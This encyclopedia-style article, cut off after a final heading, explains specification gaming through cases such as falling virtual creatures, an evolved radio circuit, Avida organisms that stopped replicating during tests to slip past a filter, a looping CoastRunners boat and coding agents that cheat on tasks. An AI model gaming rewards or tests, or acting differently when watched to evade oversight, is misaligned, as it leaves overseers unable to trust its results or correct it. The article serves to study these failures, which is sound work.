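# Specification gaming in artificial evolution, reinforcement learning and language models

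## Specification gaming and the three kinds of optimizer compared

Specification gaming is behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome", as defined by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues in *Specification gaming* (2020), a post from the AI company DeepMind. The post gives the example of a student who copies homework because the teacher rewards right answers, and so learns nothing. It also describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The researchers rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it raised that face by flipping the block over instead of stacking it.

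The designer is the person or body that writes the score, and the intent is what the designer wanted the score to stand for. An optimizer is any process that finds or keeps behaviour because it scores well, and an exploit is a behaviour that earns score against the intent. A surprising behaviour is not necessarily an exploit. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that astonished experts and helped it win the game. Krakovna and colleagues place that move and the flipped block on one spectrum, with no objective way to divide it. Whether a behaviour counts as an exploit therefore depends on what the designer wanted, and people can disagree about that.

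The name "reward hacking" goes back at least to Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), who used it in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for cases where a clever, easy solution formally maximizes an objective but violates its spirit. An office-cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess, for example, might switch off its own vision. They described the problem as a generalization of wireheading, an older concern about agents that stimulate their reward signal directly. In *Specification gaming examples in AI*, Krakovna (2018) then used "specification gaming" for a wider list that included both learning agents that hack a reward function and evolutionary algorithms that game a fitness function. This grouping was a choice of terminology, not an experimental result. Many writers now treat the two terms as synonyms, though *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reserves "reward hacking" for exploits aimed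 at the reward or the measuring mechanism.

### How each optimizer produces behaviour

An evolutionary algorithm works on a population of candidates, which may be robot controllers, circuits or programs. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes the cycle. The algorithm copies candidates and randomly alters parts of the copies. A fitness function then scores every candidate; for a walking robot, the score might be the distance covered before a fall. The algorithm keeps the high scorers as parents for the next round and discards the others. Because the changes are random, this selection is the only thing that directs the search. No candidate has to learn anything during its run or contain any representation of the score.

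Reinforcement learning (RL) usually changes a single agent. Its policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The agent acts, the environment returns a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions followed by higher reward become more likely. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that gets positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. The objective is the total reward over time, so the algorithm also has to work out which earlier actions contributed to a late reward. It can only reinforce actions the agent has tried, so an action the policy never samples is not reinforced even if it would have earned a high reward.

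In pretraining, a language model learns to imitate human writing by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous body of it. RL follows. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the forms it takes. In one, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. In another, a program checks the answer. This is typically a mathematics checker or a unit test, which runs the model's code on a known input and compares the output with the expected one.

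After training, people use the model as an agent that writes code, runs it, reads the errors and tries again. The agent can still change its approach within a task, because every new output is added to the text it is working from. But it receives no reward, and its weights, the numbers that training adjusted, stay fixed.

### One exploit, three routes

Suppose a designer wants each of the ten letters in a post room's inbox moved to the right tray. Checking trays is slow, so the designer scores a sorter by how many letters have left the inbox after ten minutes. A sorter could behave in three ways.

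| Behaviour | Score: letters out of the inbox | Intended value: letters in the right tray |
|---|---|---|
| Read each address | 6 | 6 |
| Guess from the first letter of the town | 8 | 4 |
| Tip the whole inbox into one tray | 10 | 1 |

The first optimizer, evolution, starts with a population of eight sorting programs, of which five read, two guess, and one tips because of a random change to its code. Each round the algorithm keeps the four highest scorers and adds one copy of each. After one round there are two readers, four guessers and two tippers. After two rounds no readers remain, and after three all eight programs tip. Over the three rounds, the average score rises from 7 to 8, 9 and then 10, while the average number of letters in the right tray falls from 4.9 to 3.8, 2.5 and then 1. No program changes its behaviour, so the averages change only because the mix of programs does.

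An RL agent can start from the same mix, held as probabilities within one policy. It reads on 62.5% of trials, guesses on 25% and tips on 12.5%, for an average reward of 7. A common kind of training rule compares each reward with that average. Reading earns one less than average, so it becomes rarer. Guessing earns one more and tipping three more, so both become more common, and tipping grows fastest. Once the average passes 8, guessing earns less than average and also becomes rarer. Given enough trials, the agent tips nearly every time. If its policy had initially given tipping zero probability, the agent would have settled on guessing.

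With a language model, the starting mix of behaviours comes from text. Human writing describes careful clerks, and also people who sweep everything into a drawer before an inspection, so all three behaviours may be available before any reward arrives. RL on the letter count then pushes the model towards tipping much as before, but training on human preferences usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting point. In the version that Wang and colleagues give, training maximizes the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved. Under that rule, the best policy's probabilities are the starting probabilities multiplied by e^(reward/β) and rescaled to add up to one. With the same score and starting mix, the model reads 45% of the time and tips 25% if β is 4, but reads 7% of the time and tips 73% if β is 1.

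Now the developer fixes the weights, and a user asks the finished agent to clear the inbox, mentioning that the supervisor will count what is left. The agent tips the letters into one tray. It may have learned this habit in training, where tipping letters, or something like it, earned reward. But it could do the same thing even if every checker in training was sound, by inferring from the user's request that an empty inbox is what matters. In that case the count played no part in selection and affected the agent only through the description it read.

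### The general view

On the general view, gaming follows from optimizing an imperfect score, whether the optimizer works through mutation, gradients or language. A score doesn't capture everything the designer wants, so some behaviours score better than they deserve. A process that keeps high-scoring behaviour will drift towards them if it can reach them. Krakovna and colleagues accordingly blame the misspecified task rather than the RL algorithm, so they expect that a very good algorithm might find an intricate exploit that a poorer one would miss.

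Dharna and colleagues describe a case that fits that prediction. Researchers trained agents on NetHack, a dungeon game, to reach a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. Their agent succeeded 40% of the time, far more often than earlier methods. It did this by staying on the first level, eating a yellow mold that causes hallucinations, and waiting until a nearby monster took on the Oracle's appearance, which the reward function counted as reaching the Oracle. The researchers speculated that earlier algorithms had not found the trick because they explored less effectively. This is plausible, but the researchers did not isolate the cause.

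Wang and colleagues offer a recent version of the general view for language models and multimodal models. They define a proxy gap, the true value of an output minus its score. In the post room that gap is 0 for reading, −4 for guessing and −9 for tipping. They argue that every training signal simplifies a rich set of human aims, and so gives the same score to behaviours of very different worth. Strong optimization then finds the places where the gap is widest. The third force they describe is that model and evaluator adapt to each other, which can give them shared blind spots.

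Dharna and colleagues make the broadest claim, that reward hacking "is not specific to a particular optimization algorithm". They base this on two cases in which evolution and RL produced similar results. Evolution produced creatures shaped to fall over instead of walking, and RL later produced closely related body shapes. Under both methods, robots also slid or scrambled along without using their feet.

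That sentence can be read in two ways. The weak reading is that more than one algorithm produces exploits, which a couple of sound examples are enough to establish. The strong reading is that all these exploits have the same cause, so the next kind of optimizer is likely to produce them too. Recurrence alone does not establish the strong reading, because similar behaviour can have different causes. Collections of striking cases also rarely record how often gaming could have occurred but did not.

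People sometimes state the claim as independence from the "substrate", a word that can mean at least three things. For Lehman and colleagues it is the physical medium. They quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett, for whom evolution occurs wherever there is replication, variation and differential fitness, whether in DNA or some other material. Dharna and colleagues instead vary the learning algorithm, often on much the same computers. A third possibility is to vary the kind of agent, which could be a controller that reads joint angles, a model that reads its own instructions, or the staff of a hospital. Independence in one of these senses does not imply independence in the others. For example, evolution and RL both produce a sliding robot, but this is poor evidence about an agent that can understand what its designer meant.

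### The separate-mechanisms view

Critics of the general view can accept that score and intent diverge in all these cases, but they deny that the divergence explains the behaviour. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a post that makes this argument most clearly, separates two meanings of the term. In misspecified-reward exploitation, training reinforces unwanted behaviour because the reward function scores it highly. The Lego arm is an example, and diagnosing such a case requires knowing what reward the agent trained on. In task gaming, a model cheats on a task described to it in words, whatever its training history.

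A flawed reward function and a model that games its tasks can each occur without the other. A preference model that scores agreement slightly too highly will train a language model to flatter, but that language model need not cheat on any stated task. Models have also learned to game tasks from training in which every outcome label was correct, and from documents about reward hacking. Repairing the reward function deals with the first problem, but it may do nothing for a model whose cheating comes from an excessive tendency to make itself look successful.

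The distinction bears on most of the evidence about current coding agents. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, calls the behaviour a general phenomenon, but only in the sense that it is common to several models and developers, all of which train language models in broadly similar ways. A reader commenting on the post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* quotes a METR footnote which says that a model gets no reward for its scores on METR's tests. METR takes the cheating as a sign that the model learned to cheat for reward in training. The post's author replies that this is one plausible cause among several. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, divides the field more finely, into exploiting learned rewards, exploiting visible tests, manipulating the execution environment and neglecting qualities that nobody measures,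 and warns against pooling these into one rate.

Whether an agent games its reward can depend as much on its pretraining as on the reward function. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment in which OpenAI researchers pretrained agents on videos of people playing Minecraft, a building game, and then applied RL. A glitch let an item appear in an agent's inventory without the agent making it, and the reward function counted the item. Both agents were trained with this flawed reward, but only the one pretrained on a broad range of play learned to use the glitch. The other had specialized in the first few minutes of play, where people constantly make basic tools.

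Defenders of the general view can plausibly reply that a finished agent's gaming may result from optimization during its training. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested this on four pairs of openly available models, each pair consisting of a model before and after RL training in reasoning. Across eight settings, the later model gamed more often in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. The average rise was 301% in coding settings and 43% elsewhere, and the training data had included coding problems. Rewarding a model in training therefore seems to increase its later gaming. But the earlier models gamed too, and some could not get far enough in the harder settings to have a chance to cheat, so part of the rise may reflect greater competence. Earlier studies had left open whether hacking originates purely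 in RL or is already latent after pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, the further training on example answers that usually comes before RL. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that hacking learned in the supervised stage leads to catastrophic hacking under RL, even in otherwise weak models. A comparison that gives different optimizers the same environment and the same score could separate the contribution of the score from that of the optimizer.

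## Virtual creatures that fell over instead of walking

Dharna and colleagues base their claim about all optimizers on simulated bodies that had to move across the ground. The oldest date from 1994, when Karl Sims, then at the computer maker Thinking Machines, evolved creatures made of rigid blocks in a physics simulator. Sims (1994) presented the successful ones in the video *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, along with a separate reel of outtakes in which creatures found unexpected ways to cheat.

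Sims let both the body and the way it moved evolve. Each creature grew from a graph of genetic instructions, in which every node specified a block's dimensions, its type of joint and how many times to repeat it. The nodes also held small networks of simulated neurons, which used joint angles and touch to set the forces at the joints. A mutation could therefore stretch a block, add a limb or change the timing of a movement. In a typical run of 300 creatures, the top-scoring fifth survived each round, and altered or recombined copies of them filled the remaining places.

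For movement on land, a creature's score was its average ground velocity over a life of ten simulated seconds. Lehman and colleagues, including Sims, report that the hope was for clever limbs or snake-like motion. Instead, the creatures became tall and rigid, and fell over. Some somersaulted, which kept them moving longer.

### Why falling earned speed

A uniform rod of height h, with its foot fixed in place, is a simple model of a falling creature. When the rod falls flat, its centre of mass moves h/2 horizontally. Over a ten-second test, a 2-metre rod therefore averages 0.1 metres per second and a 20-metre rod averages 1 metre per second, which is a slow walk. The top horizontal speed of the centre of mass also rises with height. It is √(gh)/3, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, or about 1.5 metres per second for the 2-metre rod and 4.7 for the 20-metre rod.

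The energy for this comes from the starting position. A standing rod of mass m and height h has mgh/2 of potential energy only because the simulator placed it upright, and it can release that energy by falling, without muscles or a controller.

This also suggests why evolution would reach falling before walking. In the rod model, a mutation that makes the body 10% taller raises the score by 10% without any other change. Crawling needs both limbs and well-timed forces, and a limb that moves at the wrong moment may add nothing to the score. Falling would also score lower in a longer test. Over 100 seconds, the 20-metre rod would average only 0.1 metres per second, while a creature that could walk would score about the same as before.

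Sims dealt with the problem by first running the simulator without muscle forces or friction until each creature's centre of mass had reached a stable low point, and only then starting to score it. Without friction, the ground can't push a falling creature sideways, so its foot slides out and its centre of mass drops straight down. After this change, successful creatures shuffled, hopped, moved like inchworms or rocked themselves along by wagging an appendage. Sims accepted all of these, since "walking" in the experiment meant any form of locomotion on land.

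### The jumpers that did not jump

Peter Krcah, of Charles University in Prague, later bred creatures to jump, using a different simulator. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached during the test. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres off the ground. Occasionally, though, the winner was a tall tower that stood still and scored well because its centre of gravity was high from the start.

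Krcah then changed the measure to the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. A motionless tower would score almost nothing, because its lowest block stays on the floor. But the new runs also produced some very tall creatures, with scores nearly ten times better. Lehman and colleagues describe them as having a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung up into the air as the body turned over.

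The new score still depended on the creature's height. When the body turns over, the foot can rise by roughly the length of the pole, lifted by energy from the falling head. If the head is much heavier than the foot, it supplies more than enough energy. The loophole existed because the block was chosen only once, at the start. If the score had tracked whichever block was lowest at each moment, the somersault would have earned little, because the head becomes the lowest part as soon as the creature is upside down.

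Krcah's two exploits and Sims's falling creatures all depend on a tall body, but blocking one would not have blocked the others. Letting the tower settle would not have shortened it if it was already stable. The revised jumping score removed the tower's advantage, but a top-heavy body could still use its potential energy.

### Creatures that exploited errors in the physics

A tall robot would fall over in a laboratory much as it did in the simulator, but some of Sims's other creatures moved in ways that no real body could. The swimmers' simulator at first used Euler's method, which calculates motion in small time steps and treats velocity and acceleration as constant within each step. This works well for slow movements, but the errors add up for fast ones, and some creatures swam at unrealistic speeds by rapidly twitching small parts of their bodies.

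A weight on a spring shows how such an error can create energy. At each step, the simplest form of Euler's method multiplies the weight's energy by 1 + (ωΔt)², where ω is the rate of oscillation in radians per second and Δt is the step length in seconds. If ωΔt is 0.01, the energy grows by 0.01% per step, which few people would notice in a short test. If it is 0.5, the growth is 25% per step. A body that oscillates fast therefore gains energy from the error, and a search that rewards speed will favour such bodies.

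The jumpers in Sims's experiment benefited from a separate error in the collision code, which threw a creature into the air if it knocked the corners of two of its own parts together in a certain way. Sims fixed these errors, and the simulator in the published work used a more accurate integration method with variable step lengths.

Nick Cheney and colleagues had a similar problem when they evolved soft robots made of many small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, assuming that smaller robots were more stable. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. With the longer steps, a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed them out, which added energy to the robot. Repeated pushes made the robot vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. If the corrective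 force is proportional to depth, like a spring's, doubling the time step doubles the depth and quadruples the energy. To prevent this, the researchers increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum robot size and changed how the simulator chose its time step.

In these cases the score was not obviously at fault. Distance covered is a reasonable measure of swimming or crawling, and a better measure of speed would still have rewarded the twitching. Selection used only the final score for both the swimmers and the falling creatures, so speed counted the same whether it came from a limb, gravity or a rounding error.

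### Ha's falling walker

RL usually starts with a body that has already been designed. In *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design*, Ha (2018) let the algorithm change the body as well as the controller. In one of the tasks, BipedalWalker, a head on two legs must cross a two-dimensional course within a time limit without falling over. The algorithm adjusted the lengths and widths of the four leg parts together with the controller's weights. Each dimension could change by up to 75% from the original.

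Within that limit the results were sensible, and none of them were specification gaming. In one run the legs shrank to a third of their original area, and the walker hopped along on them. It scored 359 on average, against 347 for the original body. On a harder course with pits and obstacles, adjustable legs cut the training needed from about 4,600 rounds to under 1,400.

The results that match Sims's come from runs without the limit, which Ha put on a web page of bloopers. In some of them, the rear legs grew longer early in training, so the walker tumbled further down the course. With a scaling rule that made large changes in size easier, the algorithm produced an extremely tall walker that fell over and landed at the exit. A falling rod reaches about its own height from its foot, so this walker was probably about as tall as the course was long.

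This exploit is very close to Sims's. In both, the body starts upright, the score rewards movement along the ground, and the search can make the body taller. Ha's world has two dimensions instead of three, and the walker always has two legs, while Sims's creatures could have any arrangement of blocks, but these differences hardly affect the mechanics of falling. To prevent the exploit, Sims removed the energy of the starting position, while Ha ruled out tall bodies. In one of Ha's runs on the harder course, two of the four leg parts still ended up within about 1% of the maximum length allowed, though long legs are also useful for crossing pits.

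The optimizers are more similar than the labels "evolution" and "RL" suggest. Ha's method, a population-based version of REINFORCE, draws 192 complete candidates, each with its own body and controller, from a bell-shaped distribution. Each candidate attempts the course 16 times, and its score R is its average total reward, which the method does not trace back to particular actions. The algorithm then shifts the mean of the distribution. For a given dimension, such as leg length, each candidate contributes R(w − μ)/σ² to the shift, where w is the candidate's value, μ is the current mean and σ is the standard deviation. If long-legged candidates get more reward than short-legged ones, the next 192 have longer legs on average.

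Like Sims's method, Ha's tries out a population of varied bodies, gives each one a single score for its whole attempt, and produces more bodies like those that scored well. It does not copy parents as Sims's did, but Ha notes its connection with evolution strategies, a family of evolutionary algorithms, and writes that "learning and evolution are just two sides of the same coin". Because the method scores only whole attempts, we can infer little from the result about RL methods that assign credit to separate actions. Ha left it to later work to compare the bodies that different RL algorithms would produce.

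Even so, the mechanics give some reason to expect the same exploit with other methods. If the score rises steadily with height, almost any method that can vary height and keep what scores well should end up with a tall body that falls. That supports the general view for this task and suggests that the exploit comes from the score and the starting position. It also depends heavily on what the search can change, because an agent with a fixed body of ordinary height can gain very little by falling, however good its learning algorithm is.

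### Walking without feet

The second pair of cases involves fixed bodies. Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot that could recover quickly from a broken leg, so they first used simulated evolution to build a large stock of different gaits. Their quality-diversity algorithm, MAP-Elites, divides possible behaviours into cells and keeps the best candidate found for each cell. Here, the fraction of time that each of the six feet touched the ground determined a gait's cell, and its score was its walking speed.

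One cell required each of the six feet to touch the ground 0% of the time. The team assumed it would stay empty, but evolution filled it with a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The first few tenths of a second did not count, so the robot could turn over without penalty. Sims had left the start of the simulation out of the score to stop creatures from profiting from a fall, but in Cully's experiment leaving it out made the feet-free gait possible.

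The RL counterpart comes from *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (Batra, Fontaine and colleagues, 2023), which used a simulated humanoid and an archive of gaits indexed by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. Tasks like this normally end an attempt when the torso drops below a set height, but the team later told Dharna and colleagues that they had removed this cutoff to see what would happen. The humanoid immediately fell down and learned to push itself along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet almost never touching the ground.

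| Experiment | Body | Simulated world | Score | What the search was for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sims | Blocks in any arrangement | Three-dimensional, rigid bodies | Average ground velocity over ten seconds | The highest score |
| Ha, without the size limit | Two legs of adjustable size | Two-dimensional (Box2D) | Reward for crossing the course | The highest average reward |
| Cully and colleagues | Fixed, six legs | Robot simulator | Walking speed | The fastest gait for each combination of six foot-contact times |
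| Batra and colleagues | Fixed, humanoid | Three-dimensional (Brax) | Forward progress and stability, less energy used | The best gait for each combination of two foot-contact times |

The last two rows differ in body and simulator, but the searches had nearly the same goal. Both were designed to fill every cell of an archive indexed by foot contact, including the cell for no contact, so finding a gait that didn't use the feet was part of the goal. The researchers were surprised because they had thought such a gait was impossible. Whether it went against their intent is debatable, and the two surveys classify the two gaits differently, elbow-walking as a valid solution and hip-gliding as an exploited weakness in the environment.

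The humanoid's algorithm combines RL with evolutionary methods, so it isn't a clean example of RL either. Batra and colleagues keep one controller at the centre of the search. PPO, a standard RL algorithm, estimates three separate changes to that controller, one to increase its score, one to increase its left-foot contact and one to increase its right-foot contact. The method mixes these changes in random proportions to produce a batch of new controllers, and enters them in the archive. An evolution strategy then adjusts the proportions towards those that improved the archive most, and PPO moves the central controller in the resulting direction.

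The RL component does affect what the search can find. When the team replaced PPO with another RL algorithm, TD3, and kept the rest of the framework, the search failed to find high-performing humanoid gaits. But that comparison was about overall performance, not walking without feet. Testing whether hip-gliding depends on the archive would require removing the height cutoff and training the same humanoid with PPO alone, rewarded only for the standard task. If it still moved without using its feet, that would be much better evidence that the exploit arises in both RL and evolution.

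## Circuits and digital organisms that exploited how they were tested

Sims could find and correct the faulty code because a simulator contains only the physics that its programmers wrote. When a circuit is tested on real hardware, anything in the room can affect the result. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes circuits that Layzell evolved on a physical board. Some of them scored well by picking up radio waves from nearby computers.

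### The evolved radio

An oscillator is a circuit that turns a steady power supply into a repeating signal. Engineers usually set its timing with a capacitor, which stores charge, and a resistor, which controls how fast the charge drains. Large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so Layzell wanted an oscillator without capacitors that ran at 25 kHz, or 25,000 cycles per second. His apparatus connected ten transistors through a grid of electronic switches. To test each candidate circuit, a computer set the switches, waited 5 milliseconds for the measuring equipment to settle, and took 20 samples of the output over the next 2 milliseconds.

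At first Layzell rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of an oscillation. That gave evolution almost nothing to select, because a random network of transistors is very unlikely to oscillate. He therefore decided to reward the amplitude of any output, even noise. For a signal above 60 Hz, the score was

a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

where a is the average amplitude, f is the average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of the 20 frequency readings, and k is a constant. The last bracket is largest when the frequency is on target, and the ratio reaches 1 only if the frequency holds steady. At 60 Hz or below, the score was just a. Layzell chose that limit so that no circuit could earn frequency points from the 50 Hz hum of the British mains, which means he had foreseen one stray signal in the laboratory, but not the one that mattered.

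Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1% of the target frequency and with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Some other circuits scored highly with signals of only 10 to 50 millivolts, and Layzell saw on an oscilloscope that their frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were probably amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory. The metal tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial and led to an open switch with an impedance of at least 100 million ohms, so the circuit drew almost no current from the faint signal. In many of the circuits that didn't oscillate, the output voltage rose when somebody's hand came near.

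The amplitude term explains why evolution first kept amplifiers, which it could then improve. An amplifier scored more than a silent circuit even if it amplified only noise. But the real oscillators had stronger signals than the radios, so amplitude alone is unlikely to account for the radios' high scores. The radios also needed frequency points, which they could get because the frequency detector responded to any signal above 10 millivolts, whether or not the circuit had generated it.

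The short sampling time then hid the instability. A radio signal that averaged 24 kHz, with its lowest reading in the 2 milliseconds at 98% of its highest, would earn 94% of the available frequency points. If the same signal ranged from 10 to 30 kHz over a full second, a one-second test would give it at most a third of the points. Layzell couldn't drop the amplitude term, because the search had failed without it, but a longer sample or a second test away from the computers would probably have exposed the radios.

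Even the real oscillators sometimes met the scoring criteria only under the conditions in which Layzell had tested them. Some stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, and swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the oscilloscope as an electrical path to ground and failed without it.

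The radio circuit amplified whatever reached its aerial, and would have done so whether or not anyone was scoring it. Bird and Layzell regard it as a new kind of sensor and write of its "knowledge of" the world, but it was only sensitive to radio waves.

### Organisms that stopped replicating during a test

Charles Ofria later had to deal with programs that behaved differently when they were tested. He had created Avida with Christoph Adami and C. Titus Brown. Avida is a software platform in which small programs copy themselves, with occasional errors, and compete for space. It needs no fitness function to rank these digital organisms, because the ones that replicate faster take over the population. Researchers can also give organisms extra processor time for performing tasks such as adding two numbers, and *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* explains that the extra time increases their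 replication rate.

In research published in 2001, Ofria and colleagues studied how organisms cope with high mutation rates. Ofria wanted to separate robustness against harmful mutations from the benefit of performing tasks, so he tried to block every mutation that made replication faster. According to Lehman and colleagues, the system paused whenever a mutation occurred and measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment. It deleted mutants that replicated faster than their parents and left the rest in the population.

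Replication rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. Ofria eventually realised that the test gave organisms the same input numbers every time. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those numbers. Their measured rate was therefore zero, no faster than any parent's, so the filter let them through. In the main environment, where the inputs varied, they replicated faster than their ancestors.

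The filter had no lower limit on replication speed, so it kept mutants that failed to replicate during the test. Deleting those mutants too would have caught this exploit, but an organism that slowed to its parent's speed during the test would still have passed. Under either rule, organisms could pass the test without maintaining the constant replication rate Ofria wanted.

### A 50% chance of passing

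Ofria next drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the inputs in the main environment. This helped, but replication rates kept improving because organisms now performed the rewarded tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of not performing it during the test and therefore passing.

A simple model shows why this is an advantage. Suppose that an organism makes one copy of itself per round, or two if it performs the task. A group that never performs the task doubles every round. If each organism performs it with probability p, the group grows on average by a factor of 2 + p each round. Suppose also that each mutant is tested once and then produces exact copies, which aren't tested because they contain no new mutation. The table starts with 100 mutants of each type.

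| Chance of performing the task | Mutants that pass the test | Organisms after 4 rounds | Organisms after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 1,600 | 102,400 |
| 25% | 75 | 1,922 | 249,000 |
| 50% | 50 | 1,953 | 477,000 |
| 75% | 25 | 1,430 | 618,000 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The test removes half of the 50% group once, but the survivors and their descendants copy faster in every round, and by the fourth they outnumber the group that never performs the task. In Avida, space is limited and new mutations bring new tests, so the real numbers would have differed. The trade-off remains, though, because a test that samples behaviour once will pass some organisms that copy faster on average.

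Tracking replication rates along each line of descent finally solved the problem. The system deleted, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. A lucky result in a separate test no longer helped an organism, because the system checked the replication that determined which organisms spread.

### How selection can tie behaviour to a test

An Avida organism can respond to its inputs without anything resembling perception. *The phenotypic plasticity of an evolving digital organism* (Fortuna, 2022) describes how the organism stores 32-bit inputs in registers, which are small memory slots. Some instructions compare two registers and, depending on the result, skip the next instruction, so the input can change which parts of the program run. Fortuna notes that such a change might even leave an otherwise viable organism unable to produce viable offspring.

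Suppose a mutation makes an organism skip its copying code whenever the input meets some condition, and the fixed test numbers happen to meet that condition. The filter keeps this mutant because it is not faster than its parent. If random inputs rarely meet the condition, the mutant also loses very little in the main environment. If only one 32-bit number met the condition, it would come up about once in 4.3 billion random inputs.

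Later, one of its descendants acquires a mutation that lets it perform a rewarded task. Normally, the test would detect the resulting faster replication and the filter would delete the organism. But this lineage doesn't replicate at all during the test, so the mutation survives and spreads. The filter may even have preserved the halting response. If the system also measured parents in the test environment, a mutant that lost the response would have seemed faster than its parent, and the system would have deleted it.

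As with the post-room programs, this can happen without any organism learning, because the filter only changes which programs remain. The same kind of instruction could also produce the 50% strategy if half of all random inputs met its condition, since the comparison would then work like a coin toss.

This is a reconstruction, since the published anecdote doesn't include the organisms' code. In a more recent experiment, the cue is known exactly. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) began with random 32-byte programs for an emulated Z80, a simple processor. Each program first took a test that required it to compute a polynomial for three inputs. The researchers then chose some programs and paired each with a partner. A program could copy itself over another only during a pairing. A program that failed the test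 had a 30% chance of being chosen. For one that passed, the chance was 1 − C × k/512, where k is the average number of steps it used in the test and C is the size of the penalty for long runs.

With C at 0.3, a program that ran for all 512 steps would have a 70% chance, while one that stopped after 50 would have a 97% chance. Stopping early in the test therefore raised a program's chance, but a program that stopped before copying itself in a pairing would leave no copy. Programs could distinguish the two situations using register D, which held the test input, a whole number from 0 to 15, during the test and always held 0 at the start of a pairing. In a minority of runs, programs evolved an instruction to halt only if D was not zero. This happened more often under heavier penalties, though the correlation across 800 runs was weak, at 0.21.

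These programs computed the polynomial correctly, and the penalty existed to encourage short runs, so they weren't gaming anything. But they show that a program can act differently in a test by making a single comparison with zero. This doesn't always work, because one time in 16 the test input is 0. The comparison then comes out as it would in a pairing, and the program doesn't take the branch that halts it.

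### Whether the organisms understood the test

Dharna and colleagues write that Ofria's organisms had an "understanding of the test" which they expressed only through strategic changes in behaviour. This is true of the organisms that halted if understanding means only responding differently to a test, but that definition also covers simple mechanisms such as locks. In the usual sense, an organism would need some representation of being examined, or of what happens to those that fail, and the reported behaviour doesn't require one. To halt, an organism needs only an input that differs between the test and the main environment, and an instruction that depends on that input.

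Ofria's first repair was to randomise the inputs. The test still took place in isolation after every mutation, yet halting gave way to another strategy. This is some evidence that the organisms had been responding to the input numbers rather than to other features of the test. An organism that performs a task half the time need not recognise a test, because it follows the same rule everywhere and passes if it happens to be slow when the system measures it.

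The comparison still supports the practical warning that Dharna and colleagues draw from it. Some researchers hope to catch harmful behaviour in language models by reading the reasoning the models write out. But Ofria's organisms, whether or not they understood anything, got past a control without producing any reasoning, so the absence of suspicious text doesn't rule out that a model behaves differently when it is being tested.

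### A language model that remarked on its test

The language model in their comparison is Claude 3 Opus. In 2024, the AI company Anthropic tested whether it could find one sentence in a large collection of unrelated documents. The documents were about programming languages, startups and finding work you love, and researchers inserted a sentence naming figs, prosciutto and goat cheese as the best pizza toppings. The model found the sentence when they asked about pizza toppings. It added that the sentence seemed out of place and might have been inserted as a joke or to test whether it was paying attention.

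This was not specification gaming either, because the model gave the right answer and gained nothing from its remark. The remark also arose differently from the behavior in Avida, where organisms responded to specific numbers that the filter had used repeatedly, and the response spread because organisms that had it survived. If Ofria chose new numbers, organisms that halted only for the old ones would replicate as usual until selection produced another response. Nothing in the account suggests that anyone had selected Claude for its response to that sentence. Claude had learned from human writing what usually belongs together in a document and how people check one another's attention, and it could apply both to a cue that was probably new to it. It might well have made a similar remark about a different out-of-place sentence.

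The remark alone doesn't show what computation produced it, and Dharna and colleagues leave open whether a model's written reasoning can be trusted. A language model that can describe a test could still learn the kind of response the organisms evolved. If some feature of the training tasks reliably indicated when the model was being checked, and behaving differently in those cases earned more reward, RL could reinforce that difference whether or not the model ever mentioned it.

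## The boat that scored points without finishing the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an RL agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games and used its score as the reward, assuming that a boat with a high score would race well.

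The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its laps to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. On average it scored 20% more than human players, and more than a boat could score by completing the course normally.

The boat earned more reward by going in circles than it could have by racing. By contrast, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) mentions agents in several Atari games that failed to maximize their reward because they settled into loops that repeatedly gave a small reward but were worse than other ways of playing.

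The exploit also depended on the layout of the course. Dharna and colleagues think the agent would probably not have learned to circle without the lagoon, or if the targets had been in slightly different places. A designer could not have told whether the rule "points for targets" was safe by looking at the rule alone.

### When circling pays more than finishing

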